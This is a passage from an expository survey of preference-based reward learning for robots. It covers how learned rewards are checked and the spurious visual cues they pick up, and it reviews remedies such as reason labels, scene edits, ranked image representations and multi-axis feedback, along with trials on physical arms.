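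Other learned rewards have still worked when used to train new policies. Metcalf and colleagues trained fresh policies on frozen rewards learned from an error-free scripted teacher. On the walker, these policies usually did slightly worse than the originals. On the quadruped, the new policies trained on their dynamics-aware reward did better than the originals whenever the reward had been learned from more than 200 labels, and they learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. Plain PEBBLE rewards gave mixed results. The dynamics-aware reward is also learned from unlabelled steps, so it contains some information about behaviour that the comparisons don't.

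*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of highway traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic control. With more training than was used during the repair, the traffic policies held steady and the pandemic policies improved, but the insulin policies eventually got worse. The paper suggests training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair. None of these tasks involves a robot arm, and the hand-written reward supplied much of the information.

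Whether a learned reward can train a fresh policy matters less to someone who only wants the robot already trained. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that a method whose reward can't do so has learned a policy rather than a reward. This matters when an engineer wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or another robot.

### What each check can detect

| Check | What it requires | What it can reveal |
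|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Held-out labels | Errors on behaviour like that in the training data |
| Scoring a good and a bad policy with the learned reward | A policy known to be good | Whether the reward or the reinforcement learning failed |
| EPIC distance | The true reward | Errors on whichever transitions the engineer chooses |
| Saliency map | Inputs that a person can interpret | Features that push the reward in the wrong direction |
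| Divergence from the training data | The trained policy's trajectories | Behaviour on which nobody has tested the reward |
| Retraining | Robot time and a way to judge the result | Errors that the original policy never ran into |

Test accuracy does have some value. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out trajectories and the performance of policies trained on it. It measures accuracy by the average error in the model's scores, which is a stricter test than ranking trajectories correctly.

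An average can also hide a consistent mistake. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that scores videos of robots against a written instruction. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the arm had failed by opening the wrong drawer. Those failures barely affected the average because they made up only 17% of all failures.

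Luo and colleagues propose checking the reward on the policy's own failures before training. Attempts at the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. This suggested that training would make wrong-drawer attempts more common, and it did. The check can only catch failures that the untrained policy already produces, so it would probably have missed the fast spinning in Reacher, which was largely absent from the recordings.

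As with the Mirage reward, the EPIC distance depends on the choice of transitions. In Feeding, Tien and colleagues compared a reward learned from noisy labels with one learned from error-free labels. The noisy-label reward was closer to the true reward on the recorded data (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on the transitions that the trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). Hiding features raised the distance on the recorded data from 0.165 to 0.684, so those data were enough to reveal the problem. The EPIC distance can also wrongly suggest a problem. In a small grid, McKinney and colleagues found that it grew with longer training while fresh policies continued to do well.

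A saliency map shows the slope of the learned reward for each input, meaning how much the reward would change if that input changed slightly. In Feeding, the reward kept rising as the spoon moved backwards, even past the mouth, where it should have started to fall. In Reacher, the slope for speed was small, and Tien and colleagues saw the problem only when they also looked at how widely the speed varied. A person has to know which slopes are wrong, and this is much easier for an input labelled "distance to mouth" than for a pixel.

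To measure divergence, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell steps in the recordings from steps taken by the new policy. High divergence means the classifier can easily separate them. In Feeding, divergence rose from 4.7 to 13.2 with noisy labels and to 45.7 with hidden features. But in Reacher with the largest dataset, it was slightly lower with noisy labels than without them. High divergence doesn't prove that the behaviour is bad, because the robot may have found a better method than any in the recordings.

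Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy close to the recordings by subtracting the divergence from the reward. They tested four strengths of this penalty, and performance got even worse. They think the policy learned to exploit errors in the classifier as well as in the reward.

### Human labels, other tasks and online questions

Programs generated the labels in all these retraining and misidentification tests. In the main tests of Tien and colleagues, the labels had no errors, so labelling mistakes can't explain the failures, and adding noise made the results worse. A person with the same preferences who compared the same 324 trajectories could at best have produced the same ranking. People might still do better if they could choose what to compare or explain their answers, but these experiments didn't test that.

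A more serious limitation is that Tien and colleagues picked tasks that exhibit reward misidentification, so their results can't show how common it is. The HalfCheetah results with more data, the probable effect of a larger network in Feeding, and the results of Metcalf and colleagues all suggest that it is far from universal. The experiments by Tien and colleagues do establish that a learned reward with test accuracy above 95% can still train a useless policy, since a few clear cases are enough to show that this can happen.

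Questions asked during policy training could also correct the error, as they can in the online benchmarks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), policies persistently exploited the learned reward only when the feedback was frozen.

Tien and colleagues found that collecting more comparisons during training wasn't enough to produce a good policy. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, had the scripted teacher compare them with one another and with the original recordings, and continued training both the reward and the policy. This added more than 22,000 comparisons even with the smallest set of recordings. Test error was very low, but the policy remained poor. They call this experiment preliminary. Ten trajectories from one policy may be so alike that each round adds little coverage.

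Results also depend on what the new behaviour is compared with. In the *Repairing Reward Functions* experiments, standard online learning often swung between good and bad policies as labels accumulated. Comparing each new policy with a fixed reference policy, and mainly lowering rewards that were too high, gave steadier results. The paper proves that if answers are error-free, reflect regret and cover every possible pair, the robot does at least as well as the reference policy once its policy stops changing.

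Even with that guarantee, the robot's policy can be much worse than the best one. Suppose the robot drops a mug into a sink under the reference policy and has learned to put it on the counter, but the person wants it on a shelf. Every comparison between the sink and the counter confirms the current reward. The robot never tries the shelf, so the person never gets to say that it would be better.

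## Controlled tests with camera images

Tien and colleagues tested reward models that received short lists of measurements. A reward model that receives camera images can fit the labels using anything visible that happens to differ between preferred and rejected videos, such as the background or the lighting.

### Why images leave more rewards possible

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers and people compare 500 pairs of clips. Each answer constrains the weights in only one direction, the difference between the two clips. That leaves at least 48,652 independent directions in which the weights could change without affecting any of the 500 predicted answers. Some set of weights would usually fit all 500 answers even if the rater had tossed a coin for each one. With a state vector of 20 numbers, 500 varied comparisons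 would normally leave no such direction.

A neural network can represent even more rewards, and which one it learns may depend on what is easiest to detect. A red cube and a blue cube of equal size differ in every pixel they cover, while two red cubes that are 12 and 10 pixels wide differ in only 44 pixels around the edge.

Camera position can also change the reward. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares rewards for the same simulated attempt seen through two cameras. Changing the camera altered the rewards of an earlier visual model, ReWiND, by 18.5%, and those of the paper's own model by 3.2%. When *MARVL* (2026) switched the camera every five steps during a correct attempt, the raw reward from a vision-language model fluctuated drastically. These rewards did not come from pairwise comparisons, but a network trained on comparisons could also become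 sensitive to camera position, especially if most of the preferred clips came from one camera.

However, a reward should sometimes change with the camera view. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes a test in which a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer. Most of the reward models scored the attempt lower from the wrist camera's images than from the front camera's. That is reasonable, because the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and its images don't show whether the robot succeeded.

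Policies trained on demonstrations have similar problems. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists viewpoint, background and lighting as incidental cues these policies may rely on. In *CUPID* (2025), a physical arm had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. After a program removed the demonstrations that caused failures, mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background, the policy succeeded in 84% of attempts.

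### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the red and blue boxes, tested the same problem in a simulator. Each scene contains a red cube and a blue cube of different sizes, and the arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger one. In each task, the larger cube is always the same colour during training. A program pairs a clip of the arm handling the larger cube with a clip of it handling the smaller one, and always marks the first clip as preferred. The reward model learns from 500 such pairs per task, with 64 steps per clip. The test then swaps the colours.

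The table shows the share of test pairs that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model ordered correctly, averaged over three runs. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the model received each cube's colour, size and position as numbers.

| Task | Larger cube in training | Images, same colours | Images, swapped colours | Numbers, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | Red | 83.3% | 16.7% | 54.0% |
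| Push | Blue | 100% | 61.0% | 98.7% |
| Place | Blue | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.0% |
| Pull | Red | 100% | 5.3% | 86.7% |

A reward based only on size would order every pair correctly with either colouring. One based only on colour would score 100% before the colours were swapped and 0% after, and one that ignored both cues would score about 50%. A score far below 50% means the reward model has learned a cue that now points the wrong way. On the pulling task, it got 94.7% of the pairs wrong, which it could hardly do without detecting colour reliably. On the picking task, the scores before and after the swap add up to exactly 100%, as they would if swapping the colours reversed every prediction. Scores near 50%, as on the placing task, are harder to interpret because they could come from a reward that uses both cues or neither.

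In a second test, the misleading cue was the background. The preferred clips showed a scripted policy pushing a puck with a little random noise in its actions, and the rejected clips showed the same policy with ten times as much noise. The floor was blue in the preferred clips and grey in the rejected ones. A variant with a wall in the way reversed these colours. When the backgrounds were swapped, the standard model ordered only 23.3% of pairs correctly for pushing and 11.3% for pushing past the wall. The two behaviours in each pair looked very different, so the model could have learned to distinguish them by movement alone.

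### More comparisons of the same kind

When the inputs were numbers instead of images, no score fell below one half. Size is then a single input, as easy to use as colour. The experiment with numbers also differed in using 1,000 pairs per task and clips of only four steps, so images may not explain the whole difference in scores.

Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons only in the version with numbers. They trained one standard model on picking and placing together, with 200 to 2,000 pairs per task. Increasing the number of pairs tenfold raised its accuracy with swapped colours from 57.3% to 69.3% on picking and from 66.7% to 76.7% on placing. With the original colours, its accuracy was nearly perfect at 1,000 pairs, so testing only with those colours would not have revealed the problem. As in the box example, no additional pair could contradict a reward for colour.

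### Asking for a reason

Their remedy, called ReCouPLe, asks for a short reason with each answer, such as "the cube is larger". It works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$.
2. A trainable network turns each step of a clip into a vector and adds these up to give $\phi$. The reward of the clip is $\phi\cdot\theta$.
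3. The program splits $\phi$ into a part that points along $\psi$ and a remainder at right angles to it. This also splits the reward into two parts, $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$:

$$r_\parallel = \frac{(\phi\cdot\psi)(\psi\cdot\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}, \qquad r_\perp = \phi\cdot\theta - r_\parallel$$

4. The program trains the network so that $r_\parallel$ alone explains the person's choice. If the person preferred A to B, the loss is

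$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\parallel(A)-r_\parallel(B))}} \;+\; \lambda_1\big(r_\perp(A)-r_\perp(B)\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{|r_\parallel|}{|r_\parallel|+|r_\perp|}-\alpha\Big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, applied only to the part of the reward along the reason. The second penalises any difference in the rest of the reward between the clips. The third keeps the network from putting the whole reward into $r_\parallel$ by penalising any share above $\alpha$.

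Suppose clip A has a total reward 2.6 higher than clip B. Of that gap, 0.8 lies along the reason "larger" and 1.8 comes from the remainder, where the network has encoded colour. The standard loss is only 0.07, so training would change little. In the new loss, the first term is 0.37 and the squared difference in the second is 3.24, so training widens the gap along the reason and closes the gap in the remainder.

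The formula does not tie $\psi$ to size, though. If red cubes were larger in every task, the network could encode redness along $\psi$ and satisfy all three terms. Using the same reason in tasks with opposite colours discourages this, because redness along $\psi$ would explain the choices in picking but contradict those in pushing. In all the colour and background tests, ReCouPLe learned from at least two tasks with opposite correlations.

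The next table shows how much each component contributed in the tests with images and swapped colours. The third row shows a simpler way to use reasons, which trains the model to score the preferred clip higher along $\psi$ but also lets the remainder explain the choice.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% | 32.3% |
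| Comparisons, four tasks together | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% | 70.5% |
| Reasons added as an extra target | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

More than half of the total improvement came from training on four tasks together, which requires no reasons. Results were worse with only picking and pushing, where picking was at 16.7% without reasons and 70.7% with ReCouPLe.

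A second version of the method replaces the squared difference with the milder condition that the gap along the reason should exceed the gap in the remainder. It did best in the background test, where the program gave several different reasons, with 79.3% for pushing and 90.0% for pushing past the wall.

People don't have to explain every answer. In the version with numbers, ReCouPLe trained on picking and placing with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. With swapped colours, it scored 78.3% on picking, against 82.0% with reasons for every pair and 60.0% with none. On placing, it scored 94.0% whether a quarter or all of the pairs had reasons. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases slightly improved both scores.

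These results depend on reasons that a program generated from the true reward. A person might give a vague reason or name something other than what decided the choice. All the tests took place in simulation. For images, Hwang and colleagues report only the accuracy of the reward, and Tien and colleagues showed that high accuracy on test pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. When the inputs were numbers, Hwang and colleagues also trained policies, which succeeded more often with ReCouPLe's rewards than with those of the standard model.

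ReCouPLe thus assumes that the person can name the deciding feature and that the designer can supply tasks in which the misleading cue varies. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns from both preferences and reason labels, for criteria such as safety and smoothness.

### Saying what should change

Typed feedback can also replace the comparison. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches one clip and types what should be different, such as "move farther from the stove". Naming one of five features and a direction can convey up to 3.3 bits, while a comparison conveys at most one bit.

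The program first has to learn what such sentences mean. It trains on pairs of trajectories with a sentence describing how B differs from A, and minimises

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\psi\cdot(\phi_B-\phi_A)}}$$

where $\psi$ now stands for the vector of the sentence. The vector for "move faster" should therefore point from slow trajectories towards fast ones. When a user later says this about a clip with vector $\phi$, the program assumes that they would prefer an imaginary clip at $\phi+\psi$. It also assumes that they would prefer this clip to the ones that other sentences would have produced, since they could have asked for those changes instead. It then fits the reward to these preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula.

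In simulation, the reward learned from language improved faster than the one learned from comparisons. As labels accumulated, the comparison method predicted preferences between test clips better, but the clip it ranked highest got worse, which is a familiar problem.

Ten people then tried both methods on a physical arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan, giving 20 answers for each. They took 11.3% less time per answer with language, even though they had to type, because they watched one clip instead of two. In a survey, they rated their experience of using language 23.9% higher on average. They also rated the clip that each learned reward ranked highest, and language did significantly better over the session, though there were only 32 recorded trajectories to choose from. However, eight people found comparisons convenient, while six said the same of language.

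The method assumes that people can name what should change and that the sentence vectors represent it correctly. For the spoon task, the researchers generated the training sentences from three hand-made features: speed, distance to the pan, and success at picking up the spoon. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the model is limited to feedback about objects it saw in this first stage. The model could also learn a misleading cue at this stage. If all the fast trajectories had a blue background, the vector for "move faster" might point partly towards blue. The researchers did not test for this by swapping cues.

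### Looking for exceptions in the data

If the misleading cue sometimes fails within the recorded data, better questions could reveal the mistake without any explanation from the person. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this in six small grid worlds, where the program receives lists of numbers instead of images. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Calm water predicts success because the agent stops at the goal in good attempts, but a reward for calm water would also reward standing still anywhere else. In the other three tasks, a cue such as the goal's usual position or the key's usual colour holds 90% of the time in training but not in the test.

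The method sorts trajectories into a ranked list, as LiRE does, and uses information gain to choose which one to insert next. In a task with a field of lava, it reached an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for random comparisons. Random comparisons sometimes led to a good policy and sometimes to one that pursued the wrong goal. The method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but with five runs per task, only one difference from random comparisons was significant at the 5% level. Choosing pairs by information gain without ranking them was no better than choosing them at random.

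Chen and colleagues report that random comparisons needed ten times as much data as their method to become as consistent. That figure compares 1,500 random pairs with the 150 pairs their method started with. But their method also needed 150 human answers to sort the list, so it reduced the total number of answers fivefold, from 1,500 to 300.

The person doesn't have to name anything here, but the recorded data must contain exceptions to the cue, and the answers must contain few errors. The colour test of Hwang and colleagues had no exceptions within a task, so choosing different clips from the recordings could not have helped.

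### Changing the scene

A designer can also create the exceptions. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples several rewards that fit the answers so far, then designs environments and pairs of trajectories so that those rewards rank the two trajectories differently. In its experiments and a user study, it learned more accurate rewards from fewer answers than earlier methods. The designer has to know which parts of the environment to vary. In the box example, the program couldn't separate colour from size if it could only move the boxes.

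*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person change the scene. Suppose an arm passes too close to a laptop next to a cup. If the person pulls the arm away, its distance from both objects grows, so the correction doesn't show which one mattered. If the person instead replays the same motion and moves the laptop, only the distance to the laptop changes. The program treats the edit as a series of scenes from worst to best and fits a cost function that decreases along the series, again with a Bradley–Terry loss.

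In a test of this situation, none of the four models trained on corrections to the arm learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them assigned a high penalty near either object. With scene edits, one model learned a penalty close to the true one. It received hand-designed inputs for each object, such as its type and its position relative to the gripper. Two models that had to work out these relations penalized too wide an area, and an older model without enough information about the scene failed.

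The researchers made all the edits themselves in an extended-reality interface, and the models received object positions and types instead of images. With a camera, an edit would also help by keeping the background, lighting and viewpoint unchanged. The method assumes that the person can change the relevant object or property separately. Moving a red laptop doesn't show whether its colour matters, and a person correcting a robot can't move a heavy stove. A virtual scene makes some of these edits possible, such as changing a cup from empty to full.

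### Training the image network on rankings

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, use people's answers to change how the program represents images, instead of learning a reward from them directly. The method, called RAPL, starts with a pretrained image network and adds a layer that reduces each frame to 32 numbers. A person ranks three videos. Training adjusts the new layer so that the best video is closer to the second-best than to the worst. With $d$ for the distance between two videos, the model is

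$$P = \frac{e^{-d(1,2)}}{e^{-d(1,2)}+e^{-d(1,3)}}$$

To compute the distance, the program uses optimal transport to match the frames of two videos so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. It then rewards the robot for frames that closely match those in a video of the task done well.

The rater was a program that ranked videos by their true reward. "Similar" therefore meant similarly good, and two bad videos counted as alike even if they showed different mistakes. *SIRL* (2023) asks real people which behaviours are similar, not which they prefer. Each participant in its user study answered 100 such questions about a simulated arm. Because these answers don't depend on anyone's preferences, *SIRL* can pool them from all participants, then learn each person's reward separately.

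In Tian and colleagues' main simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL succeeded in about 70% of attempts, as often as a policy trained on the true reward. With only 25 triplets, it still succeeded in about 45%. A standard reward model trained on the same 150 rankings reached about 10% at most, and doubling its data to 300 triplets helped only slightly. Maps of the two networks' activity showed that the standard model responded strongly to the arm and the background, while RAPL responded mostly to the objects and the goal.

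RAPL also had ten expert demonstrations to match, which supply information the rankings don't. But other image networks with the same demonstrations and matching method also stayed at about 10% or below, so the rankings must have made a large difference. In a harder version with cubes and longer blocks in several colours, where only shape mattered, RAPL succeeded in about 65% of attempts. The paper doesn't report a test in which the preferred shape always had the same colour in training and the colours were then swapped.

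Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the approach with a person's rankings and a physical arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. The arm had already learned each task from 100 demonstrations but often did it in a way the person disliked, such as gripping the inside of a cup. The program used the learned reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, then used those rankings to adjust the policy. The table shows how often the person approved of the result in 15 test situations per task.

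| Task | Before | Standard reward, 20 rankings | Standard reward, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bag of crisps | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With 15 attempts, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts. RAPL beats the standard reward with 20 rankings by more than that in all three tasks, but it clearly beats the standard reward with 60 rankings only for the bag. Needing fewer rankings matters because collecting 200 for one task took about a day.

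With RAPL, the person doesn't have to name a feature, but the designer must be able to provide a video of the task done as the person likes it, and the ranked videos must vary in whatever the network should learn to ignore. If every good video had a blue background, a network that grouped videos by background would also fit the rankings.

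## Trials on physical robots

On a physical robot, somebody has to reset the objects after every attempt, and the arm can't practise for a million steps. Most physical trials therefore start from a policy that already works some of the time, or use people's preferences to tune only a few settings.

### Separate answers for speed, care and hygiene

In Freeform Preference Learning, a method by Torne and colleagues, a person watches two complete attempts side by side and decides which was better on each of several axes, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. The answers can conflict. In the earlier toast example, the person can prefer the spatula attempt on hygiene and the other one on plating. ReCouPLe also uses words, but only to give the reason for one overall choice.

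The reward model takes the name of the axis as an extra input. Let $\hat R(A\mid l)$ be the return it gives attempt A on axis $l$. If the person preferred A to B on that axis, the label adds this term to the loss:

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A\mid l)-\hat R(B\mid l))}}$$

Apart from the $l$, this is the usual cross-entropy loss, summed over all axes and pairs. If a person calls the attempts equal on an axis, the program drops that label. If people asked for an overall choice pick the spatula attempt half the time, the standard fit gives both attempts the same return. With separate axes, the model can give the spatula attempt a much higher return on hygiene and a much lower one on plating.

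The reward model is a pretrained vision-language model that receives a question about the axis, followed by frames from two cameras. It scores each moment based on that moment and everything before it, and the return is the sum of these scores. Because the axes are described in ordinary words, what the network learns about "speed" can also help it score "fast".

In one attempt at setting a table, the rewards for the separate axes rose as the robot put down each item. The reward from a model trained on overall preferences spiked near the end, when the robot wasn't completing anything. This suggests that separate axes help with credit assignment, but it is a single example.

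### Asking the policy for high scores

The robot doesn't search by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high reward. It learns by imitation, with the scores as part of its instructions. The program computes the return of every recorded attempt on $K$ chosen axes and rescales each axis to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. With $z_k$ for the rescaled return on axis $l_k$, the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions by minimising

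$$-\sum_t \ln \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\; l_1, z_1, \dots, l_K, z_K\big)$$

An example instruction for the toast task includes 0.5 for speed and −2.1 for hygiene, so the policy would learn to associate those numbers with a fairly quick but unhygienic attempt. When the robot is in use, the engineer asks for high scores instead.

Because the policy imitates recorded actions, it is less likely to learn a behavior like the fast spinning in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Errors in the reward can still do harm by giving a bad attempt a high score. The engineer also has to choose target scores similar to those in the recordings, which Torne and colleagues list as a limitation.

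### Four tasks on a Franka arm

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm, which had to set a table, move toast to a plate, fold a pair of shorts three times and put a cube into whichever of three bowls the instructions named. They compared it with two baselines that use only an overall preference for each pair and train the policy in the same way. One used the same number of pairs as the method, and the other used more pairs to bring its number of labels closer to the method's. A third baseline used no preferences and was trained to imitate the demonstrations plus any successful attempts by the robot. They ran each method about 20 times per task.

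| Task | Separate axes | Overall preference, same number of pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | Imitation of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Cube into the named bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% | 37% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points is over the next-best method, which imitates successful attempts. The gain is 41 to 42 points over the two baselines that learn from people's judgments of which attempt was better overall. On average, these two baselines did no better than imitation, which uses no comparisons.

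The bowl task favours separate axes by design, because an overall preference doesn't specify which bowl to use in a given trial. The other methods chose the right bowl 19% to 43% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Excluding this task, the average gain over imitating successes is 33 points.

With 20 attempts per method, only large differences are reliable. On the toast task, using separate axes led to 14 successes and imitating successful attempts led to 6, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. On the shorts task, separate axes led to 11 successes and the best baseline to 6, a difference that could easily be chance. The table-setting scores probably include partial credit for individual items, since their standard errors are too small for 20 pass-or-fail results. Torne and colleagues repeated the whole training three times in simulation but report only repeated attempts for the physical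 arm, so their results don't show how much performance on the arm might change if the policy were retrained.

### Three ways to count the toast labels

For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave about 1,477 labels, or about five per pair. They used 41 names for the axes, but many were synonyms, and Torne and colleagues sorted them into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up about 285 times, so people judged nearly every pair on all three. The policy used five axes.

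In the sessions Torne and colleagues timed, each separate answer was about 1.85 times faster to give than an overall comparison. At that rate, five separate answers about one pair take 2.7 times as long as one overall comparison. The table applies this to the toast task.

| | Separate axes | Overall preference, same number of pairs | Overall preference, more pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs watched | 295 | 295 | 1,492 |
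| Labels | 1,477 | 295 | 1,492 |
| Time, in units of one overall comparison | About 800 | 295 | 1,492 |
| Success | 70% | 0% | 10% |

A list of label counts could therefore show 295, 800 or 1,477 for the same task. Comparing attempts on separate axes took more human time than one baseline and about half as much as the other, and did much better than both, so extra human time can't explain the result. However, five answers about the same two attempts don't improve coverage, because they give no information about behaviour absent from both.

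The shorts task had ten axes, so matching the number of labels would have required about 2,390 overall comparisons. Torne and colleagues considered this too many and stopped at 1,336, which still took longer to collect than the separate answers for each axis.

Toast is the only task for which the paper consistently describes people naming their own axes. The researchers fixed the axes in advance for the table and the bowls, and the paper gives both accounts for the shorts. According to one, people first judged whether each fold had happened, then turned to wrinkles and alignment as the robot improved. The trials therefore provide more evidence about comparing attempts on several axes than about letting people choose those axes.

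### How much of the result came from the labels

The policy started from π0.5, a general-purpose robot model with public weights. For every task except the bowls, Torne and colleagues also had 100 to 148 demonstrations of varying quality. The policy scored 68% on setting the table when trained only to imitate these demonstrations. The 239 to 325 pairs per task therefore improved a robot that could already do part of the job. A robot starting from scratch would probably need many more.

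In simulation, Torne and colleagues trained networks from scratch on state vectors. One task was to put two objects into the right containers in the right order without dropping them. With 70 pairs and five axes, the method succeeded in 84% of attempts (standard error 9 points), while training on overall preferences with the same number of labels gave 79% (standard error 6 points). The 5-point gap is about half its standard error, so this task doesn't show that separate axes help.

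In these trials, success depended heavily on how the policy used the reward. Another baseline learned the same kind of multi-axis reward, but averaged the scores and used the average to weight each recorded attempt during imitation. It succeeded in only 18% of attempts.

A second simulated task gives clearer support for keeping the axes separate. In the recordings, a robot put a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When Torne and colleagues asked for speed and the right peg together, a combination absent from the recordings, the robot put the nut on the right peg in 253 steps. Policies trained on overall preferences took 392 to 396. The same policy also put the nut on the left peg when they changed the requested scores.

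### Choosing clips that are easy to tell apart

*SENIOR* aims to reduce the number of labels by showing people clips with obvious differences. It looks at the path of the gripper in clips of 50 steps:

1. It draws pairs of clips at random from the robot's experience.
2. It keeps the 30% with the most movement. To measure movement, it estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster within each clip. A gripper that barely moves has a high density and so a low score.
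3. It finds the main direction of movement in each clip and selects the pairs whose directions are least alike.

The last step uses principal component analysis, which finds the line the gripper moved along but not its direction along that line. Unless the software fixes the sign, two clips of the same movement can count as either identical or opposite.

*SENIOR* also gives the robot a bonus for visiting places that are common in the preference data but rare in its own experience. The tests used 250 labels for four simulated Meta-World tasks and 1,000 for opening and unlocking a door. When added to an earlier method, Meta-Reward-Net, *SENIOR* succeeded in 97% of attempts on average, while the best competing method reached 70%. When added to PEBBLE, it raised the average from 53% to 86%. On locking a door, *SENIOR* reached a success rate close to 100% with 250 labels, while other methods needed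 at least 1,000.

All these labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that adds up rewards. Every pair is equally easy for it to judge, so the tests can't show whether the chosen clips are easier for people. They show only that the clips and the exploration bonus helped the learning program. When the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong, performance dropped sharply, so any reduction in human mistakes could be valuable.

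The paper also reports four tasks on a real UR5 arm, but no one compared clips of that arm. The researchers adapted the simulator to match a real door and box, trained new policies in simulation and ran them on the arm without further training. Markers and a depth camera supplied the objects' positions. The table gives average success over the four tasks, with 20 attempts per task on the arm.

| Method | Simulation | Physical arm |
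|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 80% | 34% |
| QPA | 92.5% | 49% |
| M-RUNE | 89% | 57.5% |
| *SENIOR* with Meta-Reward-Net | 97.5% | 84% |

The policies from all six methods opened the door at least 95% of the time in simulation, but their success rates on the arm ranged from 30% to 85%. The researchers used only the best policy from each method's training runs, so the 20 attempts measure the reliability of that policy, not of the method in general.

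### Scores for peeling, and other vegetables

*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learned to peel fruit and vegetables partly from human ratings. One expert scored each stroke from 0 to 9 and sorted short stretches of it by the thickness of the peel. These labels are not comparisons, so their counts aren't comparable to those for pairwise preferences. The program fitted a reward to the scores and used it to learn corrections to a policy trained on 150 demonstrations for apples and 200 for potatoes. With the corrections, successes out of five rose from three to five on apples and from four to five on potatoes.

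The study also shows that a reward can rank pairs accurately and still lead to a useless policy. The learned reward ordered more than 90% of held-out pairs correctly, but when Lin and colleagues used it with a different offline learning algorithm, the robot failed all ten attempts, five on apples and five on potatoes. Success depended on keeping the original policy fixed and learning only small corrections to it.

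Colour was also a problem. Before any correction, a potato policy that received colour images failed all five trials. With the same images in greyscale, it succeeded in four of five. Lin and colleagues think greyscale made the policy rely on shape instead of surface appearance. The reward model used features from the same image network, so it didn't receive colour either.

They also tried the policies on produce that was not in the demonstrations. The apple policy peeled pears in nine of ten attempts, the potato policy peeled daikon radishes in eight, and the cucumber policy peeled courgettes in five. The cucumber policy failed on apples, the apple policy on potatoes and the potato policy on cucumbers.

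These trials tested the policy in changed scenes, but they didn't separately test the reward. Lin and colleagues could have tested it by comparing its scores for peeling pears with the expert's, or by using it to train a new pear-peeling policy. Torne and colleagues varied where the objects started, but they report no physical test in which a visible cue that had accompanied good attempts, such as the colour of the plate, appeared with bad ones instead. Their results therefore don't show whether the reward had learned such cues.

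### Gaits that people feel

With an exoskeleton, the person wears the robot and compares how two ways of walking feel. Atalante, an exoskeleton made by Wandercraft, has 12 motorised joints and moves the wearer's legs. Engineers compute a library of stable gaits beforehand, so the program only has to find the settings that suit the person, such as step length.

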